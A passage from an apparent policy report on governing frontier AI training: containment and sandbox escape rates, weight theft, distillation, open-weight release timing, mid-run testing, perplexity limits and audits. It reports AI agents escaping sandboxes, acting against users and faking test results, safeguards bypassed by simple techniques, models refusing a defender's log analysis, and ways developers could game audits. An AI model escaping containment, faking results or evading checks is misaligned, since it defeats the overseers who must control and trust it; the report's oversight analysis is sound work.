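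The choice between containment and prevention depends on how often strong models escape from properly isolated and monitored environments, and whether that rate rises as models improve. If stronger models rarely escape, containment is enough and the case for blocking training runs on these grounds is weak. If they keep finding new ways out of well-built sandboxes, each new model poses a risk that can't be removed by a later decision about whether to release it.

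Only a very long record without escapes could establish that containment is reliable. If a future review of 141,006 well-contained runs found no escapes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 141,006, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a company making a million runs a year would expect about 21 escapes. Most would probably do little harm, but the worst case matters more than the average. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because runs that share a sandbox also share its flaws.

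Existing records are far from complete. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many come from companies' own publications, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases, and to be able to run the models and study the training data.

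The first such reviews differ a lot in scope. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its agents had begun misbehaving in May. Anthropic's agreement lets METR look beyond the dates of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A review this broad is much more likely to show whether a model escaped because someone left a gap in its containment or because the containment was too weak to hold it.

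## Copies that cannot be recalled: stolen and openly released weights

A developer can contain a model, monitor it and switch it off only while nobody else has its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the hypothetical company's 500-billion-parameter model take up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

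A copy of a model's weights runs on its holder's own chips, without the hosted version's classifiers, and the developer can't monitor it or cut it off. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can often remove this safeguard easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A regulator could order websites to take the weights down, but couldn't find every drive that holds them.

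Control therefore disappears all at once. The company spent about $125 million on pre-training, and a thief pays none of it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that, besides the weights, the thief needs only chips to run the model, which are cheap to rent, and the model's architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights and may be possible to work out from them.

Stolen and published weights are equally hard to recall, but only publication is a decision that a regulator can review beforehand, so oversight has to address theft through security.

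### How hard the weights are to steal

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets. One needs only a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer. RAND also defines five security levels (SLs), according to the attackers each would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
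|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Good passwords and commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access for few staff, through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
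| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND based the levels on interviews with experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

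They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave, and an example shows why. At one megabyte a second, the hypothetical company's weights would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. But if the model serves 100 million sessions a day, with 2,000 tokens of output in each and four bytes per token, its legitimate answers need about nine megabytes a second. At that speed, the weights could be copied in about 30 hours.

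Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. If that is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights, but a capable state that badly wanted them might well succeed.

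*Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that a task force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt, and that company security teams are trying not to slow down development. RAND warned that some of the measures could take years to put in place, so a rule requiring them has to take effect well before training.

### What companies have confirmed

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have publicly confirmed that hackers stole its weights. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models leaked through people with legitimate access.

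The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. A company might also not notice a theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

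The other case involved Cathedral, a security startup whose researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

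Neither company found that weights had been taken. Business systems should be separate from the computers that hold the weights, so a break-in to one reveals little about the security of the other. The cases still show that attackers can get in through employees and suppliers. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and SL2 isn't designed to stop them.

Unauthorised use is much easier to recover from than theft, as an earlier lapse at Anthropic shows. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the model launched, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic still held the weights, so it could end that access. If the group had copied them, cutting off the contractor would not have stopped it from using the model.

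### Distillation by rivals

A competitor can also use distillation to obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

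Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission, and over how much that helps. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

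Distillation would be hard to prevent. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop rivals fairly easily from collecting conversations directly, but not from buying them from third parties. China has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Distillation copies less than theft does, because the student model learns only from the answers it sees. If the teacher's classifiers block working attack code, little of that code ends up in the student's training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best American models. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may instead have trained the model less on hacking. If the hypothesis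 is correct, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what rivals can copy through distillation.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones:

| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
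| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The stricter test, which requires the open model to have the higher estimated score, lengthens the delay to six months.

The gap may be even longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released, and the best of these may be well ahead of any public model.

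AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability. The October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

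### A late decision that binds only one developer

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company gave access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). Before the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say also has strong cyber capabilities.

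Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards (Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

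The company published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after presenting the model. It had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. Epoch AI also estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If that gap is measured from the model's release, GLM-5.3 was at the frontier's early-2026 level, slightly below Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision may therefore have gained somewhat more time than the dates suggest.

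The value of such a delay depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose attackers with a strong open model would do the same amount of harm every month for five years. Delaying them by six months would prevent a tenth of that harm. But if defenders repaired half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, the harm would start at a quarter of its original level after the delay, and the delay would prevent about three-quarters of the total.

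Repairs take time to reach users, however, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to install updates faster as well as write more of them.

A training ban that bound only one developer would have the same weakness, because others could still train a similar model. It might delay them longer, since they would have no leading model to distil. But defenders would also have no early access to such a model, so when a rival trained one, defenders would have to start looking for flaws at the same time as attackers.

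### A week to test Kimi K3

Many open models are available as a hosted service before their weights are published, which gives outsiders a last chance to test them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it in between and published their results on 23 July.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the frontier. In 41 attempts to build an attack, it never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive work.

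Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports. The two institutes advise governments and could not have stopped it. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A rule could require a test and a decision before weights are published, the last point at which refusing publication still works, but it would have to bind developers in the countries where open models are made.

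### What openness is good for

Open weights have advantages. As AISI notes, an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its work, and pay only for computing. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it after people come to depend on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this can't happen to a model people run themselves. Researchers can also do safety work that requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own.

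After a break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse its attack logs because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus had refused to help, according to the Next Web article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). The refusals came from safeguards meant to stop attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls that overstated because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can change its defences.

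This supports having capable open models, but not necessarily publishing the most capable model on its first day. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still did what Hugging Face needed. Cost and convenience can also limit who benefits. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal or a hospital could rent three 80 GB H100 chips for about $6 an hour at the price assumed earlier.

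### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when development can't be undone and people will later learn more about what the land is worth. Preserving the land for now has extra value because people can still develop it after they learn more. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

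The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing between hosted access and publishing the weights. Suppose the model will be in use for n periods and is dangerous with probability p, which everyone discovers after the first period. A harmless model brings benefits of b per period if hosted and b′ if open. A dangerous one does harm h per period until someone withdraws it. The developer can withdraw a hosted model after the first period, but an open one does harm in all n. The expected values are:

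Hosted: (1 − p)nb − ph

Open: (1 − p)nb′ − pnh

Open release is better only if

(1 − p)n(b′ − b) > p(n − 1)h

The left side is the expected extra benefit of openness, and the right side is the expected harm that withdrawal would have prevented. With a 5% chance of danger, ten periods, and harm twenty times as large as the hosted model's benefits, the condition becomes 9.5(b′ − b) > 9b. Openness would then have to nearly double the model's benefits, to about 1.95b. If the chance of danger were 1%, openness would only have to raise them by about 18%.

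The developer could also host the model for one period and then publish it if it proved harmless. Compared with immediate publication, this gives up one period of the extra benefit of openness, an expected 0.95(b′ − b), and avoids the same 9b of expected harm. Immediate publication is better than waiting only if b′ exceeds about 10.5b. Waiting briefly can therefore be worthwhile even when openness is very valuable, which is the strongest form of Arrow and Fisher's point.

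The calculation behind these results ignores any benefits of a dangerous model, treats harm in the distant future as equal to harm now, and assumes that defences don't improve and that nobody steals or distils the hosted model. Poor security weakens the case for keeping a model hosted. If a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of being stolen before anyone discovers the danger, and the stolen copy then does as much harm as an open one, the required b′ in the original comparison falls from 1.95b to about 1.76b.

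Competition matters more. If each period lasts three months and a rival will publish an equally capable and dangerous model six months from now, the first developer's choice affects only two periods, and openness needs to raise benefits by about 53%. If the rival publishes within three months, keeping the first model hosted prevents no harm in this calculation, though it might still give defenders time to prepare.

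The most demanding assumption is that one waiting period is enough to discover the danger. The British and American institutes had at most 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and its planned publication, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for 14. Those periods may be long enough for hacking tests that a computer can score, but the biology trial with novices took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. A developer that waits two weeks without running the tests that matter delays the benefits of publication and learns almost nothing about whether publication is safe.

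## Limits and checks during training

A developer can also pause training to test the unfinished model. On day 13 of its 26-day run, the hypothetical company could save a checkpoint, test it, report the results to a regulator, and only then decide whether to use the other half of the compute. The company can base this decision on tests of real weights, which it doesn't have before the run, and can make it before the model reaches its full capability.

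### Testing a half-trained model

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is awkward to test because it has only learned to continue text. If testers ask it to break into a practice network, it may produce more instructions instead of an attack. They therefore briefly fine-tune a copy to follow requests and use tools, then run the same capability evaluations as on a finished model.

The checkpoint also tends to score lower than expected for the compute used to train it. Developers usually adjust the weights in large steps for most of a run and in much smaller steps near the end, and the small steps improve the scores. To correct for this, testers can train a copy a little longer with shrinking steps and test the copy instead.

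The results also help predict the finished model, because loss falls along a smooth curve that the developer can extend to the end of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the second half of pre-training adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to the model's capability score. The frontier gained about 0.55 a year on that scale, so 0.12 is roughly two and a half months of progress.

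Post-training can greatly change a model's capabilities even when its loss barely changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. On a similar index from Epoch AI, the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, so the 15.5-point gain from later training was worth nearly a year of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

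A test halfway through pre-training is a good guide to the model at the end of that stage, but it doesn't reliably show how the product customers use will behave. Developers also need to test during reinforcement learning, and those results go out of date too, as AISI found with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

Pausing for tests would cost the hypothetical company $4.8 million a day in idle chips, so a company will usually prefer to test a copy of the model while the run continues. The run would use another 27% of its planned compute during a week of testing. That may be acceptable for hacking tests, which a computer can score. The biology trial with novices took eight weeks, more than twice as long as the whole run.

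### How much a halt prevents

If the day-13 test reveals a dangerous ability, the company already has weights with that ability. Stopping the run also limits capability less than the unused compute would suggest, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Stopping halfway leaves a model only 0.12 below the planned one. To end up 0.39 below, the company would have to stop after a tenth of the run, before the end of the third day, when there is little to test. Limiting the size of a run lowers capability as much as halting a larger run at that size, but it doesn't leave the company with half-trained weights of a larger model.

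A serious check is better placed between pre-training and a long course of reinforcement learning. At that point the company has a finished base model to test, and refusing permission to continue would block the kind of training that raised scores from GPT-4o's level to o1's. It is also the last chance to check the sandboxes before reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agents began to misbehave.

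Someone who stole the base model could still finish training it. In the hypothetical case, the remaining training would take 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could complete in 29 days. A criminal gang would struggle to find that many chips, but a large state would not.

OpenAI has shown that a company can halt work at this stage. It says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), although no rule required it to.

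### Tests after a fixed multiple of compute

The leading companies' first safety policies set in advance how far training could go before the next test. The limit was defined in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods.

Suppose the company's last tested model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its methods have since become twice as efficient. The new run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP then counts as 1.8 × 10^26, six times the old model. The early policies would have required tests at quite different points:

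| Policy | New tests after | When, in this example | Possible gain between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Every doubling | Days 9 and 18 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase | Day 18 | 0.23 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase (an aim) | The end of the run | 0.30 |

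The last column uses the formula from Ho and colleagues. A company with the widest spacing could make more than six months' worth of progress between tests, so it would have to set its warning threshold well below the capability level it considered dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to allow for fine-tuning, which adds little to the compute count.

All three triggers rely on the company's own estimate of efficiency. If the methods in the example had become three times as efficient instead of twice, the run would have reached Anthropic's fourfold mark on day 12, and the company would have tested six days late without knowing it.

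Later versions of the companies' policies rely more on judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold increase as a trigger but applied it to risky fields in particular, and added another trigger for six months' accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Its February 2026 version turned to risk reports every three to six months, and weakened the earlier promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced the compute multiple with "alert thresholds", scores meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to models that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds.

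Letting companies judge when to test probably suits reasoning models better than the old compute-based rule, since a short course of reinforcement learning can matter more than doubling pre-training. But because the company now decides when a test is due, knowing the compute is no longer enough for an outsider to work out whether it has missed one.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

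This is the right kind of rule for harm that begins before release. Its weakness is that the company learns it needed the safeguards by testing a model that already has the ability. A warning at a lower score would leave time to build the safeguards.

### What outsiders learn during a run

The EU's Code of Practice requires tests during development but lets companies decide when to run them. Signatories must define trigger points for lighter evaluations, which they can base on time, training compute, the stage of development or the number of people with access. They must justify these points in a written framework that goes to the Commission's AI Office. They also promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable, so the duty to stop can apply in the middle of a training run.

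The AI Office learns from the framework when the company intends to test, but it gets the results mainly from the model report, which is due around the time the model reaches the market. A company could therefore find something worrying on day 13 of a training run, decide that the risk was acceptable, and finish the run before the office heard about it.

A 2025 proposal would give outsiders more warning. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training" and to share details with their home governments where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what that could mean. Before a run, a company would share:

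- the expected start and end dates, and the compute;
- a description of the training data, such as how much of it is biological sequences;
- the expected capabilities, and whether they will approach a risk threshold;
- its plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing clusters;
- its security measures;
- the names of its testers, with their resources and the weeks they will have.

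Governments could use this information to prepare. A testing institute that knew the end date could keep staff free, and a cybersecurity agency could help guard the cluster during the run. Belfield also points out that officials could check the figures against one another. Suppose the hypothetical company reported 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 100,000 chips and 26 days. Those chips could do three times as much computation in that time, so an official would have good reason to ask how the rest of their capacity was used.

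The paperwork would take companies little work, since they already hold nearly all of this information. Secrecy is a more serious objection. Competitors can infer costs and launch plans from compute figures and dates, and a detailed account of security could help a thief. In such cases, Belfield would have companies publish a little and give governments the rest. For example, a company might tell the public that its security was sufficient, and tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it had reached. The cluster's location is harder to keep secret, because a one-gigawatt site is visible in satellite data.

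Belfield's list consists of plans and forecasts, so a government would learn from it how the company meant to watch for surprises, but not what the company saw. A short report at each of the Code's trigger points would fill this gap by giving the loss so far, the test results and any difference from the forecast. Without these reports, even a government with excellent advance notice would have to wait for the company's announcement to learn what happened during training.

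### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that companies could apply while a model is still in pre-training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

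Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, is the loss that developers already track during pre-training.

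OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on its main evaluation data, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The differences look small, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

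One advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it accounts for gains in training efficiency. If a developer doubles its training efficiency, it can build a stronger model under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to stop sooner under a perplexity limit. The developer can also tell when it is approaching a perplexity limit, because it measures loss throughout the run.

Altman and Brockman suggest in their post that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, they don't specify a value for that threshold, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

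### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in between. OpenAI's pre-training has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

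Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would get past such a limit. The study predicted the capability of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, using each model's release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole.

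If the result holds for closed models, a perplexity cap would at best roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure it does. There is also reason to expect a smaller slowdown, because the developers in the study were free to improve pre-training, and under a cap they would put that money and talent into post-training instead.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise its model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, such as training on odd data that raises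 perplexity in a way that is hard to undo.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently. If another model split the text in the earlier example into two tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. Ivanov corrected for how each model divides text and got similar results on code, web pages and other material, which suggests that the choice of text is a smaller problem than gaming.

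The third and most worrying objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pre-training could therefore slow AI development while making each new model harder to trust.

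Larsen and colleagues also expect unused methods to accumulate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised the same problem. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a company could train about three times as efficiently after a six-month limit. Its next model could then jump ahead, and a thief or a rival could use the new methods sooner.

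They still support the proposal, because they think a delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay does good, and because companies could improve a flawed standard after adopting it. They would prefer a standard that also restricts research into better pre-training methods, with a third party to judge compliance. Their argument seems right about gaming and the stockpile of methods, since auditors and amendments could reduce both. It is less convincing about reinforcement learning, because a first version that limits only pre-training would encourage this riskier kind of training as soon as it took effect.

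Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover what perplexity misses, but a company can measure them properly only after much of a model's post-training. Perplexity is still the only measure in the debate that could be used to stop a run during pre-training.

### The SAFE AI Act's power over development

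A limit agreed among companies binds only the companies that agree to it. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, would let the US government impose one. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The discussion draft has rules on release, and it would also allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.

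A bound on inputs can cover computing power, which an official can count before a run, while a bound on capability growth can be checked only once there is a checkpoint to test. A bound on compute is therefore easier to enforce but leaves more room for progress. On Ho and colleagues' estimates, capability would still rise at 55% of the actual rate with no increase in compute. Ivanov found a similar figure, 52%, when holding perplexity constant instead, so freezing either quantity seems to leave about half the progress.

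A limit on capabilities would cover gains from every source, including better methods and post-training, but officials would need a trustworthy way to measure capabilities. The limit might also stop a company from using a model it had already trained, so it would act partly after training.

The draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. That power addresses the danger Kaplan most wants a pacing rule to prevent, which is AI systems improving their successors without people in control. A rule about who does the research has the advantage of not depending on any single measure of model capability.

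The act's 18-month delay for most measures probably applies to these powers too. At 0.55 a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier would advance about 0.8 in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. CAISI needs some of the delay to hire staff and write standards, but Congress could shorten it for duties that require neither, such as reporting loss and test results during a training run. The text may still change. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quotes Beyer as seeking further comments from experts.

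### Who takes the measurements

Developers supply nearly every figure in these schemes. They estimate their own effective compute, choose which checkpoint to test and decide how thoroughly to test it. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (ARI, 2026) complain that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want mandatory, independent audits that cover development as well as finished models.

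Auditing perplexity would take relatively little compute. Running 100 million tokens of text through the hypothetical company's model takes about 10^20 FLOP, which 200 chips could do in about 20 minutes. An auditor could bring texts that the company had never seen and calculate the score on site, so the weights would not have to leave the company's premises.

Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train a copy of the model to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. This takes skilled people and far more access than outside testers have now. The auditor would also need the cluster's records to confirm that the checkpoint came from the run in question, since a company could hand over a genuine copy from day 13 while the real run was on day 20.

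## Choosing the stage, or combining both

A regulator who could act before, during or after training would still have to decide which runs to block, which models to test and which to leave alone. Each choice leads to different mistakes, which are easiest to compare on the same set of runs.

### Three policies for the same 1,000 runs

All the figures in this example are invented. Developers plan 1,000 training runs in a year, 10 of which would produce dangerous models. A compute threshold selects 49 runs, of which 9 are dangerous and 40 harmless. Testers then stop 8 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly hold back 2 of the 40 harmless ones. The testers would make mistakes at the same rates on the models below the threshold.

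| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every run above the threshold | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Test all 1,000 models | about 1 | about 50 | 1,000 |
| Test only the models above the threshold | 2 | 2 | 49 |

Testing every model blocks more harmless models than the ban does, because a 5% error rate wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless models. Applying the threshold and then the test blocks very few, since it stops only the large harmless models that the test wrongly flags. But this policy also lets through any dangerous model that either check misses, which happens with two of them.

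The threshold avoids 951 tests, which would cost $4.8 billion at the $5 million per test assumed earlier. Those tests would catch 0.9 dangerous models on average and wrongly hold back about 48 harmless ones. If each of these small models is worth $50 million, testing every model is worth the money if a dangerous one would do more than about $8 billion of harm. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to skip the small models when the harm could be catastrophic. Better reasons are that good testers are scarce and that a small developer may be unable to pay.

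Testers could also run cheap tests on every model and save expensive tests for models above the threshold. The automated hacking tests described earlier would cost about $3,600 a model, or $3.4 million for all 951 small models, but they wouldn't cover biology.

### The risk of losing control first

The table assumes that a dangerous model does no harm until testers have decided what to do with it. To drop that assumption, take one run above the threshold and let

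- p be the chance that it produces a dangerous model;
- q be the chance that a dangerous model causes the harm before the decision;
- m be the share of dangerous models that the test misses;
- f be the share of harmless models that it wrongly holds back;
- H be the harm, B the benefit of a harmless model, and K the cost of the test.

If the regulator blocks the run, there is no harm and no benefit. If the run goes ahead, society gets B from a harmless model that passes the test, so the expected benefit is (1 − p)(1 − f)B, less the test's cost. A dangerous model can do harm before the decision, with probability q, or after a test that misses it, with probability (1 − q)m. Blocking early is therefore better if

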